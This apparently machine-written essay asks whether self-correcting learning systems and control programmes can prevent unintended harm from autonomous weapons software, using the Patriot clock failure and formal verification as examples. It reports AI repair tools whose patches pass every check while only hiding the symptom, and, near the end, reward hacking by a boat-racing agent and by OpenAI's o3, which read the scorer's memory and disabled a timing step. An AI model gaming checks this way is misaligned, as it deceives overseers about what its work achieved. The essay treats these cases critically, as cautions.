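# Can self-correcting learning systems and control programmes prevent unintended harm from weapons software?

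## Weapons software, its errors and the two proposed remedies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person switches it on and limits where and for how long it may operate. After that, its sensor readings and the way its software processes them determine what it strikes. Even simple weapons can meet this definition, including landmines and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 could both select and attack targets unaided. These weapons generally attacked missiles, aircraft, vehicles or radars rather than people, followed fairly simple rules, and were supervised by an operator who could stop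 them. Governments and lawyers still disagree about which weapons the term covers, a gap that Tan (2026) calls critical in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Software of any size contains mistakes, and in a weapon a mistake can kill people nobody meant to kill. Engineers have proposed two remedies. One is a self-correcting learning system, which changes its own parameters or code in response to errors it detects. The other is a control programme, separate software that checks what the main system proposes and can block or replace it. Whether either remedy, or both together, can prevent unintended harm depends on what kinds of error occur and which of them each remedy can address.

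The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that armed forces are loosening the old constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and against what. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test from about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode", with no video link or any other way to follow what they were doing. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

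There are good reasons for caution about this story. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, points out that the claim comes from one industry figure, that Kyiv has not confirmed it, and that drones without a data link leave few logs or recordings to check. Ukraine also officially forbids its drones to make the final choice of a human target. If the account is true, it is the first publicly reported case of fully autonomous weapons killing people in combat. But it reveals very little about error, because a drone that works as Kokhanovskyy described ("Everything it sees will be killed") has no step at which it could tell a soldier from a farmer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, cites the test alongside a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians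 in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### One engagement, step by step

Roboticists describe an autonomous machine as a closed loop in which it senses, "thinks" and acts. For a weapon, it helps to split "thinking" into classifying and deciding. In a hypothetical case, a commander who wants to cut off an enemy brigade's fuel sends a drone to destroy fuel trucks on a twenty-kilometre stretch of road during the next two hours.

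The drone's camera and heat sensor turn the scene below into numbers, many times a second. At this stage the data consists only of the brightness and temperature at each point of an image, and nothing in it is labelled as a truck. Other weapons measure speed, weight, sound or radio signals.

Classifying means comparing those numbers with a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing the weapon is to attack. In older weapons an engineer writes the profile by hand, and it may be just the radio frequency of a certain radar. In newer ones it can be a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on labelled pictures. Given an image of a vehicle, the drone's network returns scores of 0.93 for fuel truck, 0.05 for water truck and 0.02 for something else. These scores rank the possible labels, but a score of 0.93 does not guarantee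 that the label is right 93 times in a hundred.

A further program then checks the result against conditions that people set beforehand, which is "deciding" only in a loose sense. It marks the vehicle for attack if the score for "fuel truck" is at least 0.90, the vehicle is on the right stretch of road, the two hours have not run out, and the heat sensor detects no one on foot within fifty metres. Guidance software then steers the drone towards the vehicle, correcting course as the vehicle moves, and sets off the charge.

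The commander in this case chose a type of target, a place and a period, but not the specific truck. As the ICRC observed in its 2019 study, the user of such a weapon does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. Each step also uses the output of the previous step without checking it, so a mistake early in the loop persists through to the explosion unless something later in the loop catches it.

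### Failure and accident

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, defines "failure" broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Software coding errors are only one of the many causes it lists, which also include human error, malfunctions, poor communications, enemy hacking, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This wording may change, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tasked the Pentagon with rewriting the directive.

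"Accident" needs a more careful definition. Weapons are built to do harm, so harm alone does not show that an accident has happened. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives a workable definition of an accident as a failure in which the weapon harms people it was not meant to harm, or does harm at a time or place that nobody intended.

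Many failures are not accidents. If the drone runs out of battery and drops into an empty field, or its network fails to recognise a single fuel truck all afternoon, the mission has failed but nobody is hurt. UNIDIR notes, however, that a weapon may keep operating in an altered way after it fails, and the failure is then much more likely to injure someone.

A weapon that works perfectly can also cause harm. The ICRC explains this by distinguishing a system's reliability (how often it fails) from its predictability (what it will do in a particular circumstance). An anti-personnel landmine has a predictable mechanism and may be highly reliable, exploding every time something heavy enough presses on it, but whoever lays it cannot know whether a soldier or a child will step there. Similarly, an anti-radar loitering weapon circles over an area until it detects a certain radar signal, then dives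 on the source. It may find and hit a radar of the right type every time, but its user does not know which radar that will be or whether civilians live next to it.

The mine that killed the child did what its designers built it to do. The directive does not cover mines, but its wording suggests how to class the case. A system can fail by not performing as intended, and malfunction is only one of the causes the directive lists, along with unanticipated situations. On that reading, the death is an accident without a malfunction, so an army that counts only malfunctions will undercount its accidents.

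### Four ways to hit the wrong truck

Suppose the drone destroys a truck full of drinking water and kills the driver. This could happen in at least four ways.

Unintended harm may result from a coding error, a mistake in a program that makes it do something other than what its specification says. Suppose a drone detects a fuel truck with a water truck behind it, and its network labels both correctly. The deciding program numbers vehicles from one, so it selects the fuel truck as vehicle number one. The guidance program numbers them from zero, so it takes number one to be the water truck.

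Software can also do harm through an oversight, when the code follows its specification exactly but the designers left out a situation. Suppose the specification describes a fuel truck as a lorry of a certain length with a cylindrical tank, because the enemy's fuel trucks look like that. Nobody on the design team knew that the local water company drives the same model. The drone correctly detects a water company lorry as matching the description and attacks it, as specified.

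A more careful specification would distinguish the two trucks by their valves and warning plates. But if dust covers the plates and the sun is low, the network might still give the water truck a score of 0.94 as a fuel truck. This is a perception error, because the specification is correct and the program follows it, but the system misidentifies the truck. An enemy can also deliberately cause such errors with decoys or false signals.

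Finally, an operator error may occur even when the drone works flawlessly. For example, an operator in a hurry picks "tankers" from a menu instead of "fuel tankers", and the drone targets tankers.

The four categories overlap. A menu with two nearly identical entries is also bad design. If the network never saw a dusty truck in training, its perception error stems from an oversight. UNIDIR's chart of causes lists coding errors, poor design, poor interfaces, poor training and civilian objects that resemble targets, and it doesn't claim that an accident has only one cause. The labels are still useful because they help investigators decide where to look. Comparing a program with its specification can expose a coding error but not an oversight, because in that case the specification itself is wrong. The comparison is also little help with a perception error, which no single line of code causes.

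### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets a standard for what a weapon should do, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction, as the ICRC puts it, requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to aim only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

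None of these rules depends on what an object looks like, so the invented mission can go wrong even when the drone identifies everything correctly. A perfect classifier would give the same score to a tanker on its way to a tank brigade, which is a military objective, and an identical tanker on its way to a hospital generator, which is not. The ICRC's 2026 paper states that when an object counts as military because of its use or purpose, its status depends on contextual cues that are poorly suited to generalised target profiles. The paper also insists that people must make the legal judgement and cannot hand it to a machine. Since they do not know which target the weapon will strike, they have to judge in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active.

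### The two remedies

The learning remedy continues a neural network's training after the weapon enters service. During training, a program gives the network a picture, compares its answer with the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the same picture would get a better answer next time. To keep making such adjustments in service, a self-correcting system needs an error signal, which is information that an output was wrong. Labels provide this signal in training, but on the battlefield it has to come from something else. For the drone, it might be the absence of fire. A fuel truck burns when a charge hits it and a water truck does not, so a strike without flames suggests that the label was false, and the system lowers the score it would give to such a truck in future. The weapon could therefore correct errors its makers never found, but in this example the signal arrives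 only after the strike has killed the driver.

A control programme leaves the main software unchanged and tests each attack that software proposes before it is carried out. It need not reproduce the reasoning behind the proposal. In the drone, it might hold a map of the permitted stretch of road, the time limit and a list of protected sites, and block any attack that breaks one of these limits. Engineers use a form called runtime assurance for physical safety. The programme monitors the machine in operation and switches to a verified backup before the machine crosses a safety limit. An ethical governor applies the same idea to law, testing each proposed attack against coded rules of war and blocking those that break them. UNIDIR observed in 2016 that developers of self-driving cars similarly surround learned software with handwritten rules and fail-safes. But the rules depend on accurate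 information. If the control programme takes the label "fuel truck" from the same network that misread the dusty water truck, it will let the attack through.

Learning in weapons takes two forms, which are easily confused. In fixed learning, engineers train the network and freeze its parameters before launching the weapon. The network still responds differently to different scenes, but the rule that maps scenes to responses stays the same. In continuing learning, the parameters keep changing after activation, so the weapon may respond differently to the same scene at different times. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's description of machine learning systems' "ability to adapt in real time" fits continuing learning but not a frozen network, however opaque that network may be.

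Only continuing learning allows a weapon to correct itself in the field, but this form of learning also worries lawyers most. In the ICRC's view, users may be unable to understand or predict what a weapon will do if its functioning changes after activation, which could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful. UNIDIR doubted how well a commonly assumed engineering safeguard, that designers can always inspect and alter the code, would work in highly autonomous systems, particularly those that optimise themselves.

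A middle course is to keep the software fixed during each mission. Engineers then collect the recordings, retrain the network, test the new version (as the US directive requires after changes) and load it before the next flight. Any error they miss in testing stays in the weapon until the next update.

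## Finding and repairing coding errors before a weapon is used

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The US Army had stationed Patriot missile batteries there to shoot Scuds down, but the battery guarding the air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. This was a failure to intercept rather than an accident like those in 2003, when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft. But few errors in weapons software are so well documented, and this one shows the difficulties engineers face when they try to remove mistakes in advance.

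Once a Patriot's radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next radar scan. It then ignores everything outside a window, called the range gate, around that spot. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time elapsed. If the time is wrong, the window is in the wrong place and the computer does not detect the missile.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Unfortunately 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., repeating for ever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), too small by about one part in a million. The rest is multiplication:

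- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error after 100 hours: about 0.34 seconds

GAO's figures show how far the window drifted as a battery kept running.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

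At about 20 hours the shift became large enough for the radar to lose a Scud altogether. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (The 687 metres assumes a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the figure would be nearer 575, but the clock error was still five times what the system could tolerate.)

### The half-finished correction

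Skeel noticed that this arithmetic does not explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are slow by 0.34 seconds, subtracting one from the other cancels that error. The remaining error is one millionth of the interval. For each second between pulses, a Scud travels a couple of millimetres in that time.

The Patriot's software was about twenty years old and had been designed to counter aircraft. When programmers adapted it for fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the full 0.34-second error remained in the result. On Skeel's account, the clock would have done no harm if the programmers had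 made the correction everywhere or not at all.

The missing calls to the new routine were a coding error, but the failure also resulted from an oversight. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, and nobody had planned for a battery that ran in the desert for four days without a restart. With restarts every few hours, the missing calls would have shifted the window by a few dozen metres at most.

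On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office in charge of Patriot software received Israeli recordings that showed the window 20 per cent off centre after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience unusual, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned Patriot crews that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long was too long. Switching a battery off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Earlier delivery might not have saved anyone, because, as Skeel adds, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

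### Testing

The oldest way to find errors is to run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the specification requires. Testing works on any program, needs no mathematics and can include the real radar and the real missile. But it reveals nothing about untried inputs, and there are too many to try them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish.

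Testers pick inputs that resemble the use they expect, so their plan misses the same cases as the design. A one-hour test of the Patriot would have shown a window seven metres off centre and raised no alarm, but a two-day test would have exposed the fault. The Army did run an endurance test after the war. Testers can use statistics to work out how many tests they need to show that failures are rare, but repeating a one-hour test would never have revealed this fault.

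Engineers can rely less on guesswork by using a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. But a fuzzer can only find errors that cause a crash or some other visible alarm. The Patriot's computer ran for 100 hours without either, even though it was calculating the wrong place to look.

### Automated repair

In the past few years developers have built systems that both find coding errors and correct them. These are usually built around a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code. A typical system finds an input that makes the program fail, works out the cause, and writes a patch (a small change to the code). Then it rebuilds the program, runs it on the same input again, and runs the program's existing tests. If any of these steps fails, the system uses the failure report to try again.

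The largest public trial of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *SoK*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers took real open-source programs written in C and Java, including the network tool Wireshark, and planted 63 security flaws in them. The teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use. A patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two, with late submissions worth half. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs that every other team had found, so a patch that blocked only one route to a flaw was likely to fail.

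DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year before. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams found 83 more in software that people use, during a follow-up that ended in March 2026.

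The success rate is impressive, and the price matters as much, because at $152 a manufacturer could search every version of a weapon's code. But a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI repair tools the same flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and the tools produced 110 patches that passed every check. Two human reviewers found that 20 of one tool's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other's 57. Some hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how many times a loop could run when the real defect was that it never ended. Others fixed one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did. Both tools used a language model from early 2025. The top two finalist teams did better, with about four in five of their patches correct, but two other teams got fewer than one in three right.

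The Patriot failed because a patch fixed some of the affected places and missed the rest. More careful checking helps, and the more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs or to fuzz the program again afterwards. But all of these checks need a sign that a result is wrong, which for the planted flaws was usually a crash. If a drone's guidance program confuses vehicle one with vehicle two, the program keeps running and gives no such sign before the drone itself crashes.

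By 2026 AI was also finding flaws faster than people could fix them. The AI company Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to company figures from May 2026, reported by The Next Web, the scan found 6,202 suspected flaws of high or critical severity, of which 1,094 had been confirmed and 97 patched. These totals deserve some caution, because VulnCheck, a security firm that reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings some months later, complained of discrepancies and said the ledger listed only a small fraction of the findings. The gap between finding and fixing flaws is narrower where a company owns the code and pays people to maintain it. Anthropic reports that the software company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five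 times the usual number of patches.

An arms manufacturer is more like Oracle than like a volunteer project, so it could probably keep up with writing patches. Installing them is harder. During the Gulf War the Army changed the Patriot's software six times, and each change put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. Programmers needed five days to write and release the correction for the drifting window, and the Army needed ten more to get it to Dhahran.

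### Proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input the code could receive. An engineer writes the specification as a precise statement, then proves that the code satisfies it, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are the best-known proof assistants.

The drone that hit a water truck did so because one program numbered vehicles from one and another numbered them from zero. The specification might require that, for every list of vehicles and every number *i*, if the deciding program selects vehicle *i*, the guidance program steers towards vehicle *i*. To prove this, the engineer has to show that the two programs use the same number for the same vehicle. The proof fails at this step because when the deciding program sends *i*, the guidance program steers towards vehicle *i* + 1. This reveals the mistake before anyone has flown the drone or thought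 of testing it with two trucks in a row.

For decades the obstacle to proving software correct was the labour involved. The landmark example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which decides which programs may use which memory) whose proof dates from 2009. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof shows that all of the kernel's C code does what its formal specification says, so it never crashes or behaves in an undefined way. That rules out entire classes of coding error, including some of the most common security holes. But the kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert, a proven compiler that translates C into machine instructions, took less work, at three person-years according to *Machine-Generated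 Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In the 2010s DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA then gave a team of professional hackers control of one of the less trusted compartments on that computer and invited them to attack the rest. They could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight controls, even when the tests moved to a helicopter in flight. This was strong evidence that, as seL4's proof implies, software in one compartment cannot tamper with another. The tests did not show whether the software inside a compartment does its own job well, so a targeting program could still pick the wrong truck while running on a proven kernel.

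### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Sceptics sometimes object that this makes this kind of guarantee mathematically impossible.

Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it will ever order an attack on a hospital. For any calculation that has nothing to do with hospitals, we could write a program that runs the calculation to its end and then orders such an attack. This program orders the attack if and only if the calculation ends, so we could use the checker to determine whether any calculation will end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

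The theorem rules out a universal inspector, a machine that could take any code a contractor supplies and always return a correct verdict. It does not show that any particular program is beyond proof, and some useful ones, such as seL4, have been formally verified. Engineers choose what to write, so they can avoid open-ended loops. They can also use a checker that may return "don't know" and reject every program that gets that result, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a computer with finite memory, because its states could in principle be listed. In practice there are far too many to list, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

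So the theorem is a poor argument against weapons software that has been proved correct. It is a stronger argument against software that rewrites its own code in the field, because every new version needs a new proof and nobody can promise in advance that a checker will find one.

### Proofs written by AI

The practical objection that proof takes too much work is weakening quickly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, with AI agents writing the proofs. The system has 6,657 lines of code, not far short of seL4, and the two MIT computer scientists needed 102 days, including the time to build their method from scratch. The finished proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but no person has to read it because the proof assistant checks it.

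The work turned up 11 bugs in software that students and teachers had used for years. One shows how a proof can catch an error that testing misses. The xv6 kernel failed to switch on a memory feature it relied on. Its developers had tested it only on a simulator that switches the feature on by default, so every test passed. The proof failed because it followed the processor's official description, in which the feature starts switched off.

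In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) let AI agents choose what to verify in three real programs, write the specifications and prove them with almost no human help. The agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot, which is close to weapons software. Small models are improving too. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on an organisation's own machines, which matters for secret code. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result on seL4, with a different set of theorems, was 27.06 per cent.

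Proving a whole program correct is harder than proving a single theorem. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, each with fixed specifications, and asked them to write the code and prove all of it correct. The best agent finished 27 projects and proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications. The ones it missed were mostly the hardest, which depend on many parts of a program working together. Each agent had only 90 minutes, so I would not treat 27 as the limit of what agents can do.

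There is therefore a strong case that coding errors need not persist in the conventional parts of a weapon's software, such as its clock, guidance and time limits. A manufacturer could get proofs for those parts for a fraction of what seL4 cost, and the price is still falling.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is what anyone wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An AI asked for a program that returns the largest number in a list might write the specification "the result is at least zero". A program that always returns 0 provably meets this specification, but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

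They then measured how much a "verified" label means. When they ran one published method for producing verified code with a recent AI model, the checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Only 1.9 per cent came with a proof tied to a separately defined specification, and 94.7 per cent stated no requirement on the result at all. This is partly because the method relied on test cases for the rest, and the paper notes that a missing link to a specification does not make a program wrong. Even with the team's own stricter method, which required every program to be proved against a separate specification, between 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs failed tests that the AI had not seen.

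People also make such mistakes. Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification in their collection by hand, but AI agents still proved that no program could satisfy some of them. This technique is valuable, but it catches only specifications that are impossible to satisfy or that contradict one another. It would miss the error in a specification that describes fuel trucks but does not account for the water company's lorries.

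Learned software raises a more basic difficulty. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that such systems will meet situations they have never experienced, and that the number of possible situations makes formal methods hard to scale. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define a fuel truck in terms of the brightness of points in an image. Engineers use neural networks largely because they cannot write such definitions. A proof that the program around the network never attacks below a score of 0.90 therefore does not show that an object scoring 0.94 is a fuel truck.

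### Would a proof have caught Dhahran?

Whether checking the Patriot's clock against a specification would reveal the error depends on two numbers that somebody would have had to choose, an error tolerance and a limit on running time. The specification might require the error in the computed time between two radar pulses to stay within the tolerance while the system's running time is below the limit. With the half-finished correction in place, the error equals the running time multiplied by 2⁻²⁰.

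If the specification sets no limit on running time, the proof fails because the clock error keeps growing, and the engineers would have found the missing calls in the laboratory. The proof succeeds if they set the limit at eight hours, which matches how the Army expected to use the Patriot, and the tolerance at 0.0687 seconds, the error at which the radar loses a Scud. The Army would then have sent the verified clock to Dhahran, where it would have failed in the same way.

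Suppose the engineers had kept the mistaken limit of eight hours but required accuracy to a thousandth of a second. The half-corrected program breaks that requirement after about 17 minutes, so the proof would have failed and exposed the coding error despite the mistaken limit. The original program would have passed, because it rounded consistently and its error therefore depended only on the short interval between pulses. A strict specification can thus make up for a wrong assumption about how people will use a weapon, but only when both happen to involve the same quantity.

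A proof would also have helped because completing it would have required someone to document a running-time limit of eight hours. The warning of 21 February gave no such figure. A crew that knew the limit could have restarted its battery in a minute and a half.

Modern software projects can still contain this kind of assumption. Late in their work on xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an AI agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete. It replied that one part was not. The theorem meant to show that files survive a power failure did not show this, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but neither researcher had read it in full, and they found the problem in time because they asked. Israeli crews made the equivalent discovery in 1991 using data recorders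 they had attached to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

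## Learning systems that correct themselves in service

Nobody can prove that a neural network recognises fuel trucks correctly, but if its training pictures lacked dusty water trucks, the obvious remedy is to add some. Weapons in service are exposed to dust, low sun and new camouflage every day. A self-correcting learning system trains further on data from these conditions, which could reduce perception errors.

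### The correction loop

For the drone that hunts fuel trucks, the loop has six steps.

1. The drone gives a vehicle a score of 0.94 as a fuel truck and attacks it.
2. Ten minutes later a second drone films the wreck.
3. An analyst sees water on the road and no fire, and marks the label "fuel truck" as wrong. This is the error signal.
4. A training program adds the picture to its collection, now labelled "water truck", and adjusts the network's parameters so that similar trucks score lower.
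5. Engineers check the new version on stored pictures and in test flights.
6. They load it into the fleet.

When a system is retrained between missions, people can take part in every step and spend days checking it. Much of the data for this kind of retraining now comes from Ukraine. A company called Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of film from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine has also opened battlefield data to British firms through a platform named Avengers AI Labs.

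Learning during a mission completes the whole correction loop in one flight, with software doing the work of the analyst and the engineers. Thomas (2026) notes in *Synthetic and federated training* that armed forces are increasingly considering this too. This learning cannot help a drone that destroys itself in its first attack. Either the drone has to pass the lesson to other drones over a data link, or the weapon has to survive its own strikes, as an aircraft that drops bombs can.

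### What experience can add

A learning system can correct an error that nobody foresaw. If the designers forgot about the water company, one recognised mistake supplies the missing picture, even if they never realise that they forgot. Because software can be copied exactly, an update can then give 500 drones what the system learned from one strike, whereas a soldier who has fired on the wrong truck can warn the rest of the unit but cannot give them the experience.

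Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, makes the most ambitious case. Many learning systems work by raising the probability of reaching a set goal, and Hua suggests that engineers may one day be able to set that goal as minimising civilian harm. Requiring a person to approve each attack could then worsen the results, because the machine would process far more information than its supervisor. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon far surpassed human players.

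AlphaGo Zero's error signal was always correct because the rules of Go determine who wins, and it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. A weapon makes far fewer strikes, and their results are often unclear. It can practise in a simulator, but the designers who forgot about the water truck also decide how it looks there, so the practice may not correct their mistake.

Robots that handle real objects are a closer comparison. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) tested a system, developed mainly at the company Skylark Labs, that keeps learning after deployment. Its main networks stay frozen. When the robot succeeds at a slightly unfamiliar version of a task, such as carrying a heavier load, it stores a compact record of what it perceived and did, and reuses that record in similar situations. On a series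 of such variations, its success rate rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent without human labelling.

That gain shows that machines can improve in the field without supervision. But the robot learned only from attempts that it had itself classified as successes. Singh and colleagues left correcting detected failures and handling situations unlike any the robot knew outside the scope of their work. Success is also much harder for a weapon to detect than for a robot, which can usually sense whether it is still holding the load.

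### Strikes that nobody can score

Suppose the drones make 100 strikes and 10 of them hit water trucks. Analysts recognise 3 of the 10 as mistakes. The other 7 enter the training data as successes, each one a picture of a water truck labelled "fuel truck". The records show an error rate of 3 per cent when the true rate is 10. (These numbers are invented, and in a real war the share of mistakes that anyone recognises would itself be hard to establish.)

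The damage done by the seven false labels depends on which features the network can detect. Assume that retraining sets the score for each kind of truck to the share of those trucks labelled as fuel trucks in the records. If the water company's lorries all have a blue stripe, the network can treat them as a separate kind. Seven of those 10 lorries are labelled as fuel trucks, so their score drops to 0.70. The drone attacks only at 0.90 or above, so retraining has stopped it from attacking striped lorries, even though analysts missed most of the mistakes. If they had recognised only one, the score would have been 0.90 and the attacks would have continued.

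Now suppose dust hid the stripe on the tanker in 40 of the 100 strikes. The network cannot distinguish the 30 fuel trucks in this group from the 10 water trucks.

| Dusty tankers | With correct labels | With labels as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "fuel truck" | 30 | 37 |
| Labelled "water truck" | 10 | 3 |
| Score after retraining | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| What the drone does | Holds fire | Attacks |

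The drone would stop attacking dusty tankers if it were retrained on correct labels, but the recorded labels are wrong, so it continues and gives its operators new data that seem to justify the attacks. Hughes, a legal scholar, warned that target recognition built on deep learning (networks with many layers) can appear to work as intended when it does not. Retraining on unrecognised mistakes strengthens that false impression.

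A mistake might go unrecognised for many ordinary reasons. Perhaps nobody films the wreck, or a water truck burns because its engine runs on diesel. Some drones, like the ten that Kokhanovskyy described, send nothing back. Even good film of a burnt-out lorry may not show who was in it.

The system can also record a correct strike as a mistake. If the drone destroys a fuel truck with an empty tank and nothing burns, the system records an error and lowers the score for similar trucks. This is hard to correct because the drone gets feedback only on trucks it attacks. Once it stops attacking a certain kind of truck, it collects no more evidence about that kind.

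A coding error can make the system correct the wrong component. When the mismatch in vehicle numbers sends the drone into the water truck behind its target, the film shows a destroyed water truck, so the system marks the network's correct label as wrong. It then trains the network to give real fuel trucks lower scores and leaves the numbering error in place.

### Learning towards the wrong goal

Better observation would cure much of this, but it would not help when the goal itself is wrong. Most neural networks learn by some version of one rule:

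new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the error measure

The error measure is a number engineers chose to represent failure, such as the gap between the network's scores and the recorded labels. Its slope shows how the measured error would change if each parameter rose slightly, so each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. The rule does not test whether the engineers chose the right measure.

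If the drone destroys a tanker taking fuel to a hospital generator, the measured error is close to zero, because the vehicle was a fuel truck and burned as expected. Training on this result reinforces the network's decision, and a thousand more strikes like it would raise the network's confidence. To correct the mistake, a person has to notice that being a fuel truck was the wrong criterion for choosing a target.

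In 2016 researchers at OpenAI showed that a learning system can score highly on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. They trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting this to teach it to finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

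Much more capable systems behave in similar ways. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, searched the scoring program's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to time the program correctly. METR found that models that cheat this way can acknowledge, when asked, that users would not want it. A capable AI model can therefore have a good idea of what people want and still pursue the measure its training rewarded. An army could use such a model to look for flaws in a weapon's goal, but people would have to ask it and then act on the answer.

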